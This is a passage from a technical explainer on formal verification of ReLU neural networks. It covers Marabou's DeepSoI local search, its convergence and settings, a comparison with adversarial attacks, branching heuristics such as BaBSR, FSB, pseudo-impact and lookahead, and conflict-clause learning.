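| IA | a1 + a2 + x | 0 | 0.15 |

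The cost of AA and II is the output y, which both queries require to be at least 0.8. For S, the cost of AI reaches 0 at x = a1 = 0.8 and a2 = 0. For U, it can't reach 0, because the conditions a1 + a2 ≥ 0.8 and a1 − a2 ≤ 0.5 give a2 ≥ 0.15, and since a1 ≥ x, the cost a1 + a2 − x is at least a2. The minimum is 0.15, at x = a1 = 0.65 and a2 = 0.15, where the first ReLU constraint is satisfied and the second is violated by 0.15. IA is symmetric to AI, with a1 and a2 swapped and the sign of x reversed.

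Suppose the relaxation of S returns the spurious solution x = 0 and a1 = a2 = 0.5. Both b's are 0, which counts as active, so the first pattern is AA. The linear program lowers this pattern's cost from 1 to 0.8. Flipping the second ReLU gives AI, and flipping the first gives IA. Either flip lowers the minimum cost to 0, so DeepSoI returns SAT after a single flip, with x at least 0.8 or at most −0.8.

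The search might have been able to stop even earlier, because one of the many relaxed solutions that minimise the cost under AA, x = a1 = 0.8 and a2 = 0, is a true counterexample. Its cost under AA is still 0.8, because AA treats the second ReLU as active, but here it is inactive. Inside the loop, the algorithm as printed tests only the cost of the current pattern, so it would miss this counterexample. Checking each linear program's solution against the true ReLUs would catch such cases and takes almost no time.

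On U, the run also starts at AA, with a cost of 0.8. Suppose the first flip leads to AI, which DeepSoI accepts because the cost falls to 0.15. From AI, one flip leads back to AA and the other to II, and both raise the cost by 0.65. DeepSoI accepts such a flip with probability exp(−6.5), or about 0.0015, so it rejects the next two proposals in 99.7% of runs. With T = 2, it then returns UNKNOWN, although the query is UNSAT. The solver splits on a ReLU, and the relaxation is infeasible on both halves.

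### A counterexample missed

Returning UNKNOWN on an UNSAT query is a minor failure, because there is no counterexample to find. It is worse on a SAT query. Removing the lower limit on z from U gives such a query, which requires only y ≥ 0.8 and z ≤ 0.5 and has x = −0.9 as one counterexample. The minimum of IA falls to 0, while the other three minima stay the same.

From AA, DeepSoI is equally likely to flip either ReLU. If it flips the first, it reaches IA and finds a counterexample. If it flips the second, it reaches AI, a local minimum with a cost of 0.15, which it can leave only by moving to AA or II, where the cost is higher. About half of all runs therefore return UNKNOWN on a satisfiable query. Raising the rejection limit T hardly helps, because even with T = 6 the chance of leaving AI before the sixth rejection is less than 1%.

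Restarting helps much more, since each new run has an even chance of picking IA straight away. Marabou's portfolio mode, which Wu and colleagues describe in *Marabou 2.0*, takes advantage of this by running the same query on each processor with a different random seed. With four processors, the chance that at least one picks IA straight away is 15 in 16. Splitting also helps. In the half where the first ReLU is inactive, x is at most 0, which makes the second ReLU active, and the linear program finds a counterexample without any flips.

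### What the convergence guarantee covers

Wu and colleagues prove that the probability that the random walk has sampled any given phase pattern approaches 1 as the walk continues. A finite number of flips leads from any pattern to any other, and each flip has a nonzero chance of being proposed and accepted. Since there are finitely many patterns, the expected time to reach any one of them is finite. If the query is SAT, at least one pattern has a minimum of 0, and the walk will eventually find such a pattern.

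The claim that DeepSoI provably converges to a solution if one exists rests on this theorem and holds only without the limit on rejections. With T = 2, the walk usually ends after a few steps, and the altered query shows that it can easily stop at a point that is not a solution. The solver's completeness comes from the search tree around DeepSoI.

The theorem also gives no convergence rate. Query U has only four patterns, so four linear programs would be enough to show that none has a minimum of 0. But a walk that has reached AI must move to a pattern with a higher minimum before it can try IA, and then has only an even chance of continuing to IA instead of going back. Getting from AI to IA takes about 1,330 proposals on average at β = 10. Guessing a pattern at random each time would carry the same guarantee and finish much sooner here. The case for DeepSoI therefore has to rest on how it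 performs within a few steps, which has to be tested experimentally.

### Settings and a greedier alternative

Wu and colleagues chose T = 2 and β = 10 because these values worked best on part of their MNIST queries. They found that performance depends most on T. They used the same values on all 11 networks in their main experiments, including networks that read traffic signs and networks that help steer an aircraft along a taxiway. Because the acceptance rule depends on scale, other values might suit some of those networks better.

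With so few rejections allowed, the walk resembles a simple descent that stops early, so the randomness in its acceptance rule may not help. Wu and colleagues compared the walk with a strategy modelled on Walksat, a well-known local search method for true-or-false formulas. This strategy moves from the current pattern to a neighbour with a lower cost if there is one, and otherwise to a random neighbour.

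On the altered query, the Walksat-style search would not get stuck at AI. It would check both neighbours, find them worse, move to one of them anyway, and have an even chance of reaching IA next. However, before making a random move it must confirm that it is at a local minimum, which means solving one linear program for every open ReLU. The smallest MNIST network has 512 ReLUs, so this is a lot of work for one step when many of them are open. The acceptance rule needs only one linear program per proposed flip. In the main experiments, it solved slightly more queries overall.

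### How many rejections to allow

In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues varied T from 1 to 6 on 360 queries, half about an MNIST network and half about a taxiway network. They used Marabou's own simplex engine and split ReLUs in a fixed order through the layers, so that T could not affect the choice of splits. The last two rows of the table cover only UNSAT queries that every setting solved.

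| T | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT answers | 192 | 199 | 196 | 204 | 203 | 207 |
| UNSAT answers | 91 | 90 | 90 | 89 | 90 | 89 |
| Mean time (seconds) | 97.75 | 129.0 | 83.6 | 108.1 | 137.0 | 187.8 |
| Mean nodes in the search tree | 12,948 | 12,712 | 6,122 | 5,586 | 6,404 | 8,948 |

(The paper puts the number of common UNSAT queries at 95, but this can't be right, because two of the settings solved only 89.)

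The gain in SAT answers makes sense, because more attempts at each node give the solver more chances to find a counterexample before it has to split. The rise is uneven, with small drops at T = 3 and T = 5, so a difference of two or three queries between neighbouring settings probably means little.

On UNSAT queries, the mean number of nodes fell by more than half between T = 1 and T = 4, which is more surprising because every flip must fail on these queries. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the bounds that simplex derives from its tableau rows. These bounds do not depend on the objective, so they stay valid when the pattern changes. Each new objective leads simplex to a different corner of the relaxation, through different rows, and may yield new bounds. The engine keeps them all, and the tighter bounds prune the search tree.

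The experiment's design supports this explanation. DeepSoI can't have found counterexamples, since none exist, and it can't have improved the choice of splits, since the order was fixed. The explanation also implies that simplex was finding bounds that DeepPoly, which had already run at each node, had missed. But Wu and colleagues did not run a version that discarded the bounds between linear programs, which would have settled the question. They also don't explain why the trees grew again at T = 5 and T = 6.

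Extra flips still take time. Dividing the mean time by the mean number of nodes gives about 7.5 milliseconds per node at T = 1, 14 at T = 3 and 21 at T = 6. At T = 3 the smaller tree more than made up for this, giving the lowest mean time of the six values. T = 4 built a slightly smaller tree but took longer. T = 2, the default elsewhere, built almost as large a tree as T = 1 and took a third longer. That default comes from runs in which Gurobi solved the linear programs, and Gurobi did not accumulate bounds in this way. Someone using Marabou's own engine may do better with 3 or 4.

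### Against adversarial attacks

If DeepSoI helps mainly on satisfiable queries, an adversarial attack might find the same counterexamples with less computation. Wu and colleagues tested this with AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks that was among the strongest available. They took the first 40 correctly classified test images for each of three MNIST networks, 120 cases, and tried to find the smallest ε at which some change to the pixels changes the network's label.

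AutoAttack requires ε as an input, so Wu and colleagues ran it inside a binary search that started with the range 0 to 0.3 and stopped when the range was narrower than 0.001. They then lowered ε by 2%, used their own solver to look for a counterexample with the same wrong label that AutoAttack had last found, and repeated these two steps until the solver either proved UNSAT or ran for 30 minutes without an answer.

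The solver found a smaller perturbation in 64 of the 120 cases (53.3%). In those cases it reduced ε by 26.3% on average, with a median of 22% and a maximum of 58%. A 22% reduction takes about a dozen successful steps of 2%, so AutoAttack's perturbations in these cases were typically well above the minimum. In the other 56 cases, the first step ended in UNSAT or a timeout. The paper does not report how many ended each way, so it is unclear how often AutoAttack's result was close to the best possible.

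This is good evidence that the solver can answer some satisfiable queries on which a strong attack fails. It is less clear how far attacks fall short in general, because the solver had much more time, up to half an hour for a single value of ε. The binary search also assumes that if AutoAttack fails at some ε, smaller values are not worth trying, so one unlucky failure early on can rule out all the smaller values.

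A second run, reported in the appendix, suggests that this matters. It used the older Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small perturbation directly and needs no binary search. The solver improved on this attack more often, in 85.2% of cases, but the median reduction was only 6% and the largest 14%. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) compared a pool of seven attacks with the exact smallest distance on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The best result from the pool overestimated the distance by only 2.04% to 4.65% on average. So, at least on small networks, several attacks together can come much closer to the true minimum than AutoAttack did inside a binary search.

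The experiment also tested the whole solver, including its search tree, splits and bound tightening, so it does not show what DeepSoI could find by itself. Wu and colleagues list its use as a stand-alone attack among their ideas for future work. The nearest later test is of a different method, BaB-Attack, which also searches activation patterns. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) built it for cases where attacks on the input fail, and describe it in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*. Zhang's slides for the work, *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, define the hard cases as those that no verifier could prove and that neither AutoAttack nor a gradient attack with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts could break. BaB-Attack found counterexamples in some of these.

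BaB-Attack and DeepSoI share the idea of preferring promising patterns with a probability that depends exponentially on a score. But where DeepSoI always has a complete pattern and changes one ReLU at a time, BaB-Attack builds patterns up from nothing:

1. It fixes the phases of a few ReLUs in every possible combination and uses bound propagation on a graphics processor to compute how badly the property could fail in each.
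2. It discards combinations in which the property can't fail, samples some of the rest with a preference for the worst bounds, and fixes more ReLUs in those.
3. It hands the most promising partial patterns to a mixed-integer solver, which has far fewer phases left to decide.
4. Meanwhile, a second search starts from inputs on which ordinary attacks almost succeeded, and frees some of their phases to look for a counterexample nearby.

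Zhang and colleagues report that this is about ten times as fast as giving the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver. They say such solvers are slow because they don't exploit the structure of the neural network, can't use near misses from fast attacks, and run mostly on CPUs. Much of this also applies to DeepSoI, which solves generic linear programs and takes its starting pattern from the relaxation rather than from an attack. Line 4 could easily be changed to start from the activation pattern of a near miss.

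### Where the time goes

DeepSoI has to solve a linear program for every flip it considers, including those it rejects. On a network with a few thousand ReLUs, this limits it to a tiny sample of the possible patterns. On the largest image classifiers, even the first relaxation can take so long to solve that DeepSoI never reaches its first flip.

The linear programs are often unnecessary on easy queries. Wu and colleagues found that ERAN, a verifier that combines DeepPoly's bounds with Gurobi, solved more queries than any version of DeepSoI when the time limit was below about 30 seconds, but DeepSoI overtook it with longer limits. They attribute ERAN's lead at short limits to the time DeepSoI spends probing at each node, when it may be better to split immediately on an easy query.

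Running faster methods first avoids part of this waste, and many current tools do so. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes several. NNV samples a fixed number of inputs before it attempts a proof. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool meant for comparison, runs only a gradient attack and then bound propagation. Agate runs an attack and a proof search side by side. Marabou did not take part, but running an attack and bound propagation before DeepSoI would suit it too. The attack can find the easy counterexamples and bound propagation can prove the easy UNSAT queries, which leaves DeepSoI the queries on which both fail.

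For those that remain, Wu and colleagues suggest making each step faster, either by using a convex solver that runs well on graphics processors or by including only some of the open ReLUs in the cost function. A shorter cost function would leave fewer patterns to search, but a minimum of 0 would then show only that the chosen ReLU constraints hold. The solver would have to check the others before returning SAT.

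## Choosing which ReLU to split

When DeepSoI returns UNKNOWN, the solver splits a ReLU, and which one it chooses can determine the size of the remaining search. On query U, both choices work equally well because splitting either ReLU settles the other and refutes both halves.

In other networks the choice matters. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, give an example with two inputs, two ReLUs and no biases:

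```
b1 = 2·x1           −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1
b2 = x1 − x2         0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
y  = −a1 + a2        query: y ≤ −0.5
```

Suppose the solver splits the first ReLU. In the inactive half, x1 ≤ 0, so b2 ≤ 0 and the second ReLU is inactive too. The output is then 0, so the solver can rule out this half immediately. Only the active half remains, and it contains counterexamples such as x1 = 0.3 and x2 = 0.7, where y = −0.6.

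If the solver splits the second ReLU instead, the inactive half gives only x1 ≤ x2. The first ReLU's input still ranges from −2 to 2, and the relaxation still admits spurious solutions such as x1 = 0 and a1 = 1. This half needs another split. (Swisa and Katz write that the active half leaves the first ReLU open as well, but there x1 ≥ x2 ≥ 0, so it must be active.)

If splitting one ReLU doesn't settle any others, the two resulting problems can each be about as hard as the original. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, observed that for many possible splits, one or even both halves took about as long to solve as the unsplit query. A bad split near the root wastes a lot of time because the solver repeats the extra work in every branch below it.

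For the same total number of ReLUs settled, a split also leaves fewer activation patterns to search if it settles them evenly across its two halves. Suppose 20 other ReLUs are open when one is split. If the split settles 9 of them in one half and 1 in the other, the two halves have at most 2¹¹ + 2¹⁹ = 526,336 activation patterns between them. If it settles 5 in each half, they have at most 2 × 2¹⁵ = 65,536. Balance also helps when the halves run in parallel. Halves that take 150 and 160 seconds finish sooner than halves that take 10 and 300, although the total work is the same.

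The most direct way to choose is to compute bounds for both halves of every possible split and keep the best split. This is called full strong branching in integer programming. With 6,000 open ReLUs, one decision would require 12,000 bound computations, so practical rules estimate the result or try only a few candidates.

### Polarity and the split-and-conquer rule

The polarity of an unstable ReLU measures how evenly its bounds lie around zero:

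```
polarity = (u + l) / (u − l)
```

The polarity is 0 when l = −1 and u = 1, and about 0.82 when l = −0.1 and u = 1. In the second case, the inactive half confines b to a narrow range and is probably easy to solve, but the active half is almost the same as the original problem. A polarity near 0 suggests a more balanced split.

Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues combine polarity with a preference for early layers, where a split can tighten the bounds of more neurons. Their rule takes the first 5% of the open ReLUs, in layer order, and picks the one with polarity closest to 0. Applying the rule takes almost no time, because the solver already has the bounds. However, the rule doesn't take the property into account, so it can pick a well-balanced ReLU that doesn't affect the relevant output.

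The rule was designed for split-and-conquer, which runs Marabou on many processors. The solver divides the query into one part per processor and gives each part a time limit. If a part times out, the solver divides it into four and gives each new part 1.5 times as long.

Polarity can also decide which half to search first. If it is positive, the solver starts with the active half, because wider bounds are more likely to contain a solution. The same preference guides Reluplex's repairs, which can set either b or a. On 680 queries about aircraft and digit networks, using polarity in both ways raised SAT answers from 101 to 105 and UNSAT answers from 458 to 461. Reordering the halves can't shorten a proof that needs both, so the UNSAT gain probably came from the repairs, because they affect which ReLU reaches the splitting limit first.

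The phase of a lopsided ReLU can sometimes be determined before the search starts. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues temporarily fix each open ReLU to its narrower phase and run the solver for two seconds. If the solver returns UNSAT, the ReLU must be in the other phase throughout the query. Marabou solved 574 of the 680 queries with this step and the direction rule, and 559 without them. The step slowed easy queries and improved the results only after about 500 seconds.

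### BaBSR: estimating the gain in the bound

Verifiers based on bound propagation usually express the property as a margin, a number that is positive whenever the property holds. If the lower bound on the margin is above 0, the query is UNSAT. A good split therefore raises that bound in both subproblems.

BaBSR estimates the rise without trying the split. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, start from a fast method that bounds each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines of slope s = u/(u − l). Working backwards from the margin, this method gives each ReLU output a a coefficient w. With c for the neuron's bias, the score is:

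```
| min(−s·w·c, (1 − s)·w·c)  +  max(0, −w) · u|l|/(u + |l|) |
```

The first term measures how much a split changes the bias's contribution to the bound. The split changes the slope from s to 0 in the inactive half and to 1 in the active half, and the score uses the smaller of the two resulting changes in the contribution. The second term is the largest error in the triangle, weighted by the coefficient. It counts only when w is negative, because a lower bound on the margin depends on the line above the ReLU only in that case.

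Swisa and Katz's example can be scored with y + 0.5 as the margin. The biases are 0, so only the second term matters. The first ReLU has w = −1 and bounds of −2 and 2, so it scores 1. The second has w = 1 and scores 0. BaBSR therefore chooses the first ReLU, which is the better choice. Polarity also chooses it if it compares both ReLUs, since their values are 0 and −1/3.

One backward pass computes the coefficients for every ReLU, however many are open. This is fast, but the score ignores how a split would change the coefficients in earlier layers. Bunel and colleagues found that the terms they kept usually dominate when the weights in each layer have similar magnitudes. When all the scores are close to 0, they are unreliable, and the solver uses another rule, such as a random choice that avoids very sparse convolutional layers.

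The same idea extends to other activation functions, where a solver must also choose a split point. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) save linear bounds on each neuron in terms of the network's inputs, so they can estimate the effect of a split without propagating it back through every layer.

### FSB: trying a shortlist

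Filtered Smart Branching (FSB), described in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021), uses BaBSR's scores only to draw up a shortlist. It first modifies the main score to favour splits that help in both halves. It then shortlists up to two ReLUs from each layer, the best by the modified score and the best by the triangle-error term alone. The solver computes quick bounds on both halves of each candidate split and chooses the candidate whose worse half has the highest bound.

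A network with six hidden layers therefore needs at most 24 quick bound computations per decision. De Palma and colleagues report that these took negligible time compared with the main bounding step, which ran many iterations for each subproblem.

The comparison uses three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 properties each and a one-hour limit per property. The learned rule in the table is a graph neural network trained to imitate strong branching, from Lu and Kumar's *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019). Times are averages that count each timeout as an hour.

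| Network | Rule | Time (seconds) | Subproblems | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 3,172 ReLUs | BaBSR | 823 | 146,700 | 20% |
| | Learned | 634 | 92,904 | 14% |
| | FSB | 546 | 85,434 | 12% |
| Wide, 6,244 ReLUs | BaBSR | 524 | 67,496 | 11% |
| | Learned | 275 | 25,337 | 6% |
| | FSB | 247 | 20,324 | 6% |
| Deep, 6,756 ReLUs | BaBSR | 234 | 15,443 | 4% |
| | Learned | 88 | 3,959 | 1% |
| | FSB | 32 | 1,702 | 0% |

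FSB performed best on every network and needed no training. The trial splits matter more than the modified score. Using that score alone on the deep network raised the average time from 234 to 256 seconds, because it tended to favor ReLUs in earlier layers, where the solver must recompute more bounds after a split.

The comparison may overstate FSB's lead because the benchmark leaves out queries that BaBSR solves easily. Its creators chose each perturbation size to make the query moderately hard for BaBSR.

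### Effects on later layers

BaBSR's score leaves out the indirect benefit of a split, which comes from shrinking the triangle relaxations of later ReLUs. *DEEPSPLIT* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2021) estimates this benefit from the relaxation errors that its bound propagation already tracks.

Every unstable ReLU introduces an error, and the solver records how much of it reaches each later neuron. The direct score of a ReLU is the error it contributes to the bound on the property. The indirect score adds a share of the scores of the later ReLUs that it affects:

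```
score(i) = direct(i) + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · score(j)
```

The share αᵢⱼ estimates how much of the error at ReLU j would disappear if the solver split ReLU i. Suppose ReLU j has an upper bound of 0.6, and error from ReLU i accounts for 0.3 of it. Removing that error would take the bound halfway to 0, where ReLU j would become inactive and need no relaxation. So αᵢⱼ is 0.5, and ReLU i receives half of ReLU j's score. The solver starts with the last hidden layer, which has only direct scores, and works backwards.

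Henriksen and Lomuscio tested this on an MNIST network with two layers of 256 neurons. Using both the direct and indirect effects, the solver needed 8,643 branches and 32 seconds to solve 75 queries. Using only the direct effect, it needed 174,040 branches, about 20 times as many, and 430 seconds to solve the same queries. They report this test for only one network.

### Pseudo-impact

DeepSoI produces its own evidence about which ReLUs matter. Each time it flips a ReLU's error term, it learns how much the minimised cost changes. Wu and colleagues keep a running average of these changes for each ReLU, which they call its pseudo-impact (PI):

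```
Δ  = |c′ − c|
PI := γ·PI + (1 − γ)·Δ          γ = 0.5, PI starts at 0
```

Here c and c′ are the costs before and after the flip. DeepSoI updates the PI whether it accepts or rejects the flip, and older changes count for less because they come from patterns that may no longer be relevant. When the solver has to split, it picks the ReLU with the largest PI, because fixing an influential ReLU should either lower the SoI, which brings a counterexample closer, or raise it, which brings a proof of UNSAT closer.

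In the run on query U, the first flip changes the second ReLU's term and lowers the cost from 0.8 to 0.15. So Δ = 0.65, and the second ReLU's PI becomes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.325. Every flip from AI raises the cost by 0.65, so the first ReLU also gets 0.325 the first time DeepSoI proposes to flip it. The two values should be equal because the two ReLUs play symmetric roles.

The tie can break before the split. The run ends after two rejections, so DeepSoI proposes three flips. If two of them are for the second ReLU and one is for the first, the second ReLU's PI rises to 0.5 × 0.325 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.4875, while the first stays at 0.325. The solver then chooses the second ReLU only because DeepSoI happened to propose flipping it more often. On query U the choice doesn't matter, since either split finishes the search.

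On a larger network, several hundred ReLUs may be open while each call to DeepSoI tries only a few flips, so nearly every PI is still 0 after the first call. If the solver split by PI at this point, it would be choosing among the few ReLUs that DeepSoI happened to try. Wu and colleagues therefore use a static rule, such as BaBSR or the split-and-conquer rule, while the search tree is less than about three levels deep. The calls to DeepSoI at those levels still update the PI values.

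Pseudo-impact takes almost no extra time, because DeepSoI has already solved the linear programs. But it can do much worse than BaBSR on some networks, as the experiments below show.

### Lookahead branching

FSB tries each candidate one level deep. A split may look good at that depth but lead to poor splits below it. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, simulate splits two levels deep, but only near the top of the tree, where a bad decision affects the most work. They adapted the idea from solvers for Boolean formulas and integer programs. In Marabou it works as follows:

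```
function LOOKAHEAD(query):
    for each ReLU i on a shortlist of 10:
        for each phase of i:
            fix that phase and tighten the bounds
            j ← the ReLU that the base rule would split next
            for each phase of j:
                fix that phase and tighten the bounds
                count the open ReLUs that this has settled
                undo the split on j
            combine the two counts
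            undo the split on i
        combine the two results into a score for i
    return the ReLU with the highest score
```

The shortlist contains the ReLUs whose phase looks most undecided from their bounds. The base rule is either BaBSR or pseudo-impact. Marabou uses lookahead for the top five levels of the tree and the base rule alone after that.

To combine two values a and b, one from each half, Davis and colleagues use a balance score:

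```
ab / (a + b + 1)
```

A split that settles 9 ReLUs in one half and 1 in the other scores 9/11, or about 0.8. A split that settles 5 in each scores 25/11, or about 2.3. A split that settles none in one half scores 0, even if it settles 50 in the other. The same formula then combines scores at the level above. If the two simulated splits below a candidate score 2.3 and 0.8, the candidate scores about 0.45.

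Each candidate requires two rounds of bound tightening at the first level and four at the second, so a shortlist of 10 takes 60 rounds per decision. (The simulated splits can also settle phases for the real search, so part of this work is reusable.)

Davis and colleagues tested Marabou on three groups of queries with a limit of 30 minutes each. NAP contains specifications defined by which neurons are active, and NN4Sys contains networks used in computer systems. The MNIST names, such as 20x20, give the number of layers and then the number of neurons in each layer. The table shows how many queries Marabou solved with each rule.

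| Benchmark | Queries | BaBSR | BaBSR + lookahead | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact + lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| NN4Sys | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| MNIST 20x20 | 500 | 183 | 192 | 130 | 141 |
| MNIST 2x256 | 500 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| MNIST 4x256 | 500 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
| MNIST 6x256 | 500 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |

Neither base rule is better on every network. Pseudo-impact solved 35 more queries than BaBSR on the network with two wide layers, but 53 fewer on the one with 20 narrow layers. This change in their relative performance is larger than the gain from lookahead on either network. Pseudo-impact may do worse on the deeper network because an early split there can settle many later ReLUs, an effect it does not measure directly.

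Over all 2,355 queries, lookahead raised the number solved from 1,192 to 1,228 with BaBSR and from 1,174 to 1,201 with pseudo-impact. The largest relative gain, from 30 to 47 on NAP, seems to depend on one setting. Davis and colleagues varied what appears to be the number of levels on which Marabou uses lookahead. Marabou solved 47 queries when this was set to five, but 36 when it was set to one, four, six or eight. A gain of about six queries therefore seems a safer expectation than 17.

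On easy queries, lookahead takes longer than the search itself. One NAP query took 0.22 seconds with the base rule and 2.48 seconds with lookahead, including 2.17 seconds of lookahead. On a hard NN4Sys query, lookahead took 7 seconds but reduced the total time from 538 seconds to 66.

Davis and colleagues also added lookahead to α,β-CROWN, a verifier that runs bound propagation on graphics processors and normally uses FSB. BaBSR chooses 15 candidates, and the score measures how much the bounds improve instead of counting settled ReLUs. The verifier uses lookahead for the first five rounds of splitting and FSB afterwards. On six groups of image queries, it solved 619 of 1,072, while FSB alone solved 617. The main benefit was speed, with average times on solved queries falling by 4% to 22%. The smaller gain makes sense because FSB already looks one level ahead.

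### Learned splitting rules

Someone verifying many properties of the same network could use the early queries to learn how to split on the later ones. Swisa and Katz did this with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error. Their learned rule takes as input each open ReLU's bounds and its scores under existing rules, including polarity and BaBSR, along with the depth of the search. It picks which ReLU to split and which phase to explore first.

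Learning from scratch took too much computation and gave no improvement. Swisa and Katz therefore trained the rule first on decisions made by the existing heuristics and then on its own searches. Training took about two hours for each of two sets of queries. The penalty for a split is:

```
(splits made in the subtree below) / (2ᵏ − 1)          k = number of open ReLUs
```

The denominator is the largest number of splits the subtree could contain, which is meant to make penalties comparable at different depths. But as written, the penalty barely distinguishes good choices from bad ones near the root. With 100 open ReLUs, a subtree with a million splits gets a penalty below 10⁻²³, hardly different from the penalty for a subtree with ten. The rule must therefore learn its choices near the root mostly from the demonstrations.

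Swisa and Katz tested it in Marabou on the aircraft networks, with a one-hour time limit. One set of queries came from the safety properties φ1 to φ4, and the other concerned the robustness of a single network. All four rules used the same strategy for the first splits of each search. The average times count each timeout as an hour.

| Rule | Safety: solved of 170 | Average time (seconds) | Robustness: solved of 2,970 | Average time (seconds) |
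|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 147 | 693 | 2,848 | 328 |
| Polarity | 143 | 771 | 2,826 | 349 |
| BaBSR | 145 | 776 | 2,794 | 377 |
| Pseudo-impact | 107 | 1,347 | 2,407 | 750 |

The learned rule did best on both sets, but only slightly better than polarity, which needs no training. It saved about 79 seconds per safety query and 21 per robustness query. At those rates, it takes roughly 90 safety queries or 350 robustness queries to make up for two hours of training. Pseudo-impact did far worse than the others, as it did on NAP.

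The main objection is that a learned rule depends on its training queries. Swisa and Katz trained on about 5% of each set and tested on similar queries about the same networks, so the results don't show whether the rule would work on another architecture. They leave that question to future work. The robustness results may also include some training queries, because they cover 2,970 of the 3,000 queries and setting aside 5% would leave only about 2,850.

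Davis and colleagues also suggest combining learning with lookahead. A learned rule could choose the shortlist of ReLUs, and the solver would then simulate splitting each one, so poor candidates could still be rejected.

### Splitting the input region instead

A solver can also split the input region instead of a ReLU. Halving the range of one input tightens the bounds throughout the network and may fix the phases of many ReLUs at once. The simplest rule is to halve the widest range. ReluVal uses gradients to find the input to which the output is most sensitive, as the survey *When to Trust AI* (2023) describes. BaBSB, which Bunel and colleagues proposed alongside BaBSR, tries halving each input's range and chooses the input whose worse half has the best quickly computed bound.

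Splitting the input region works well when a network has few inputs. Halving the ranges of all five inputs to an aircraft network gives 32 pieces, each much smaller than the original region. Doing the same for all 784 pixels of an MNIST image would give about 10²³⁶ pieces, and halving the range of just one pixel hardly changes any neuron's bounds. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues compared ordinary Marabou on one processor core with both kinds of splitting on eight cores. The table shows how many queries each method solved in an hour.

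| Networks | Inputs | Queries | Ordinary Marabou | Input splitting | ReLU splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 5 | 180 | 141 | 175 | 170 |
| Taxiway images | 128 or 2,048 | 200 | 175 | 144 | 181 |
| MNIST | 784 | 300 | 151 | 97 | 203 |

On the image networks, input splitting with eight cores solved fewer queries than ordinary Marabou did with one core. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) likewise uses ReLU splits because they work better on high-dimensional inputs.

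Unlike ReLU splitting, input splitting may never finish, because a solver can keep halving input ranges while some ReLU stays unstable in a smaller and smaller piece. DeepSplit can score inputs and ReLUs together, but to remain complete, it splits inputs only down to a set depth.

Splitting both neurons and state ranges makes more sense when a network controls a moving system over many time steps, because the state at each step has few dimensions even though the network may have many neurons. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses one gradient-based score to choose between splitting a neuron and splitting the range of a state at any time step. On two control problems with 96 pieces each, allowing splits at later steps instead of only the first made the final set of possible states 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller but took 15% to 25% longer.

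### Which rule to try first

Splitting the input region is a good first choice for a network with only a handful of inputs. If that fails on an aircraft-style network, BaBSR or polarity is a better second choice than pseudo-impact.

Splitting ReLUs is the recommended choice for image classifiers. On a graphics processor, FSB is a good default, and a few rounds of lookahead at the start usually save some time. In Marabou, pseudo-impact suits networks with two to four wide layers, while BaBSR is safer on deep, narrow networks and on specifications about activation patterns. These recommendations rest on a few benchmarks, so running both rules on a small sample is worthwhile before a long job.

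When the difficulty of a query is unknown, a reasonable approach is to run Marabou without lookahead for about ten seconds, then restart with lookahead if there is no answer. This avoids the overhead of lookahead on easy queries and adds only about ten seconds to hard ones. If a counterexample seems likely, it also makes sense to search the half with the wider bounds first.

A learned rule is worth considering only for several hundred similar queries about the same network. Even then, it should be compared with polarity on queries kept out of the training set, since its gain over polarity was small in both of Swisa and Katz's tests.

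## Reusing what the search has learned

When a solver refutes a branch, it proves that one combination of ReLU phases contains no counterexample. The basic search loop uses this fact once and then discards it, although the reason for the refutation often applies to other branches or to later queries about the same network.

### Conflict analysis and learned clauses

Conflict analysis lets Reluplex undo several splits at once when it finds a variable whose lower bound exceeds its upper bound. Suppose this happens after eight nested splits, but the contradictory bounds stem from split 5. Every branch below the chosen half of split 5 contains the same contradiction, so the solver can skip the untried halves of splits 6, 7 and 8 and go straight to the other half of split 5. To do this, it has to track which splits each bound depends on. Katz and colleagues list conflict analysis among the implementation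 details that were crucial to Reluplex's performance.

A solver can also store the conflict for later use. Take a network with three inputs between −1 and 1 and three ReLUs:

```
b1 = x1      b2 = x2      b3 = x3
y  = a1 + 0.1·a2 + a3          query: y ≥ 0.5
```

Suppose the solver makes ReLU 1 inactive, ReLU 2 active and ReLU 3 inactive. Then y is at most 0.1, so the solver refutes the branch. If r1 means "ReLU 1 is active", and likewise for r2 and r3, the refutation gives the clause "r1 or not r2 or r3", which every counterexample must satisfy.

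The contradiction does not depend on ReLU 2, because y is at most 0.1 whether ReLU 2 is active or inactive. The solver can therefore store the shorter clause "r1 or r3". When it reaches the branch where ReLUs 1 and 2 are both inactive, the shorter clause forces ReLU 3 to be active without a split. The longer clause has no effect there, since "not r2" already satisfies it. In general, a clause over k ReLUs rules out one in 2ᵏ activation patterns, which is a quarter for two ReLUs and about a millionth for 20.

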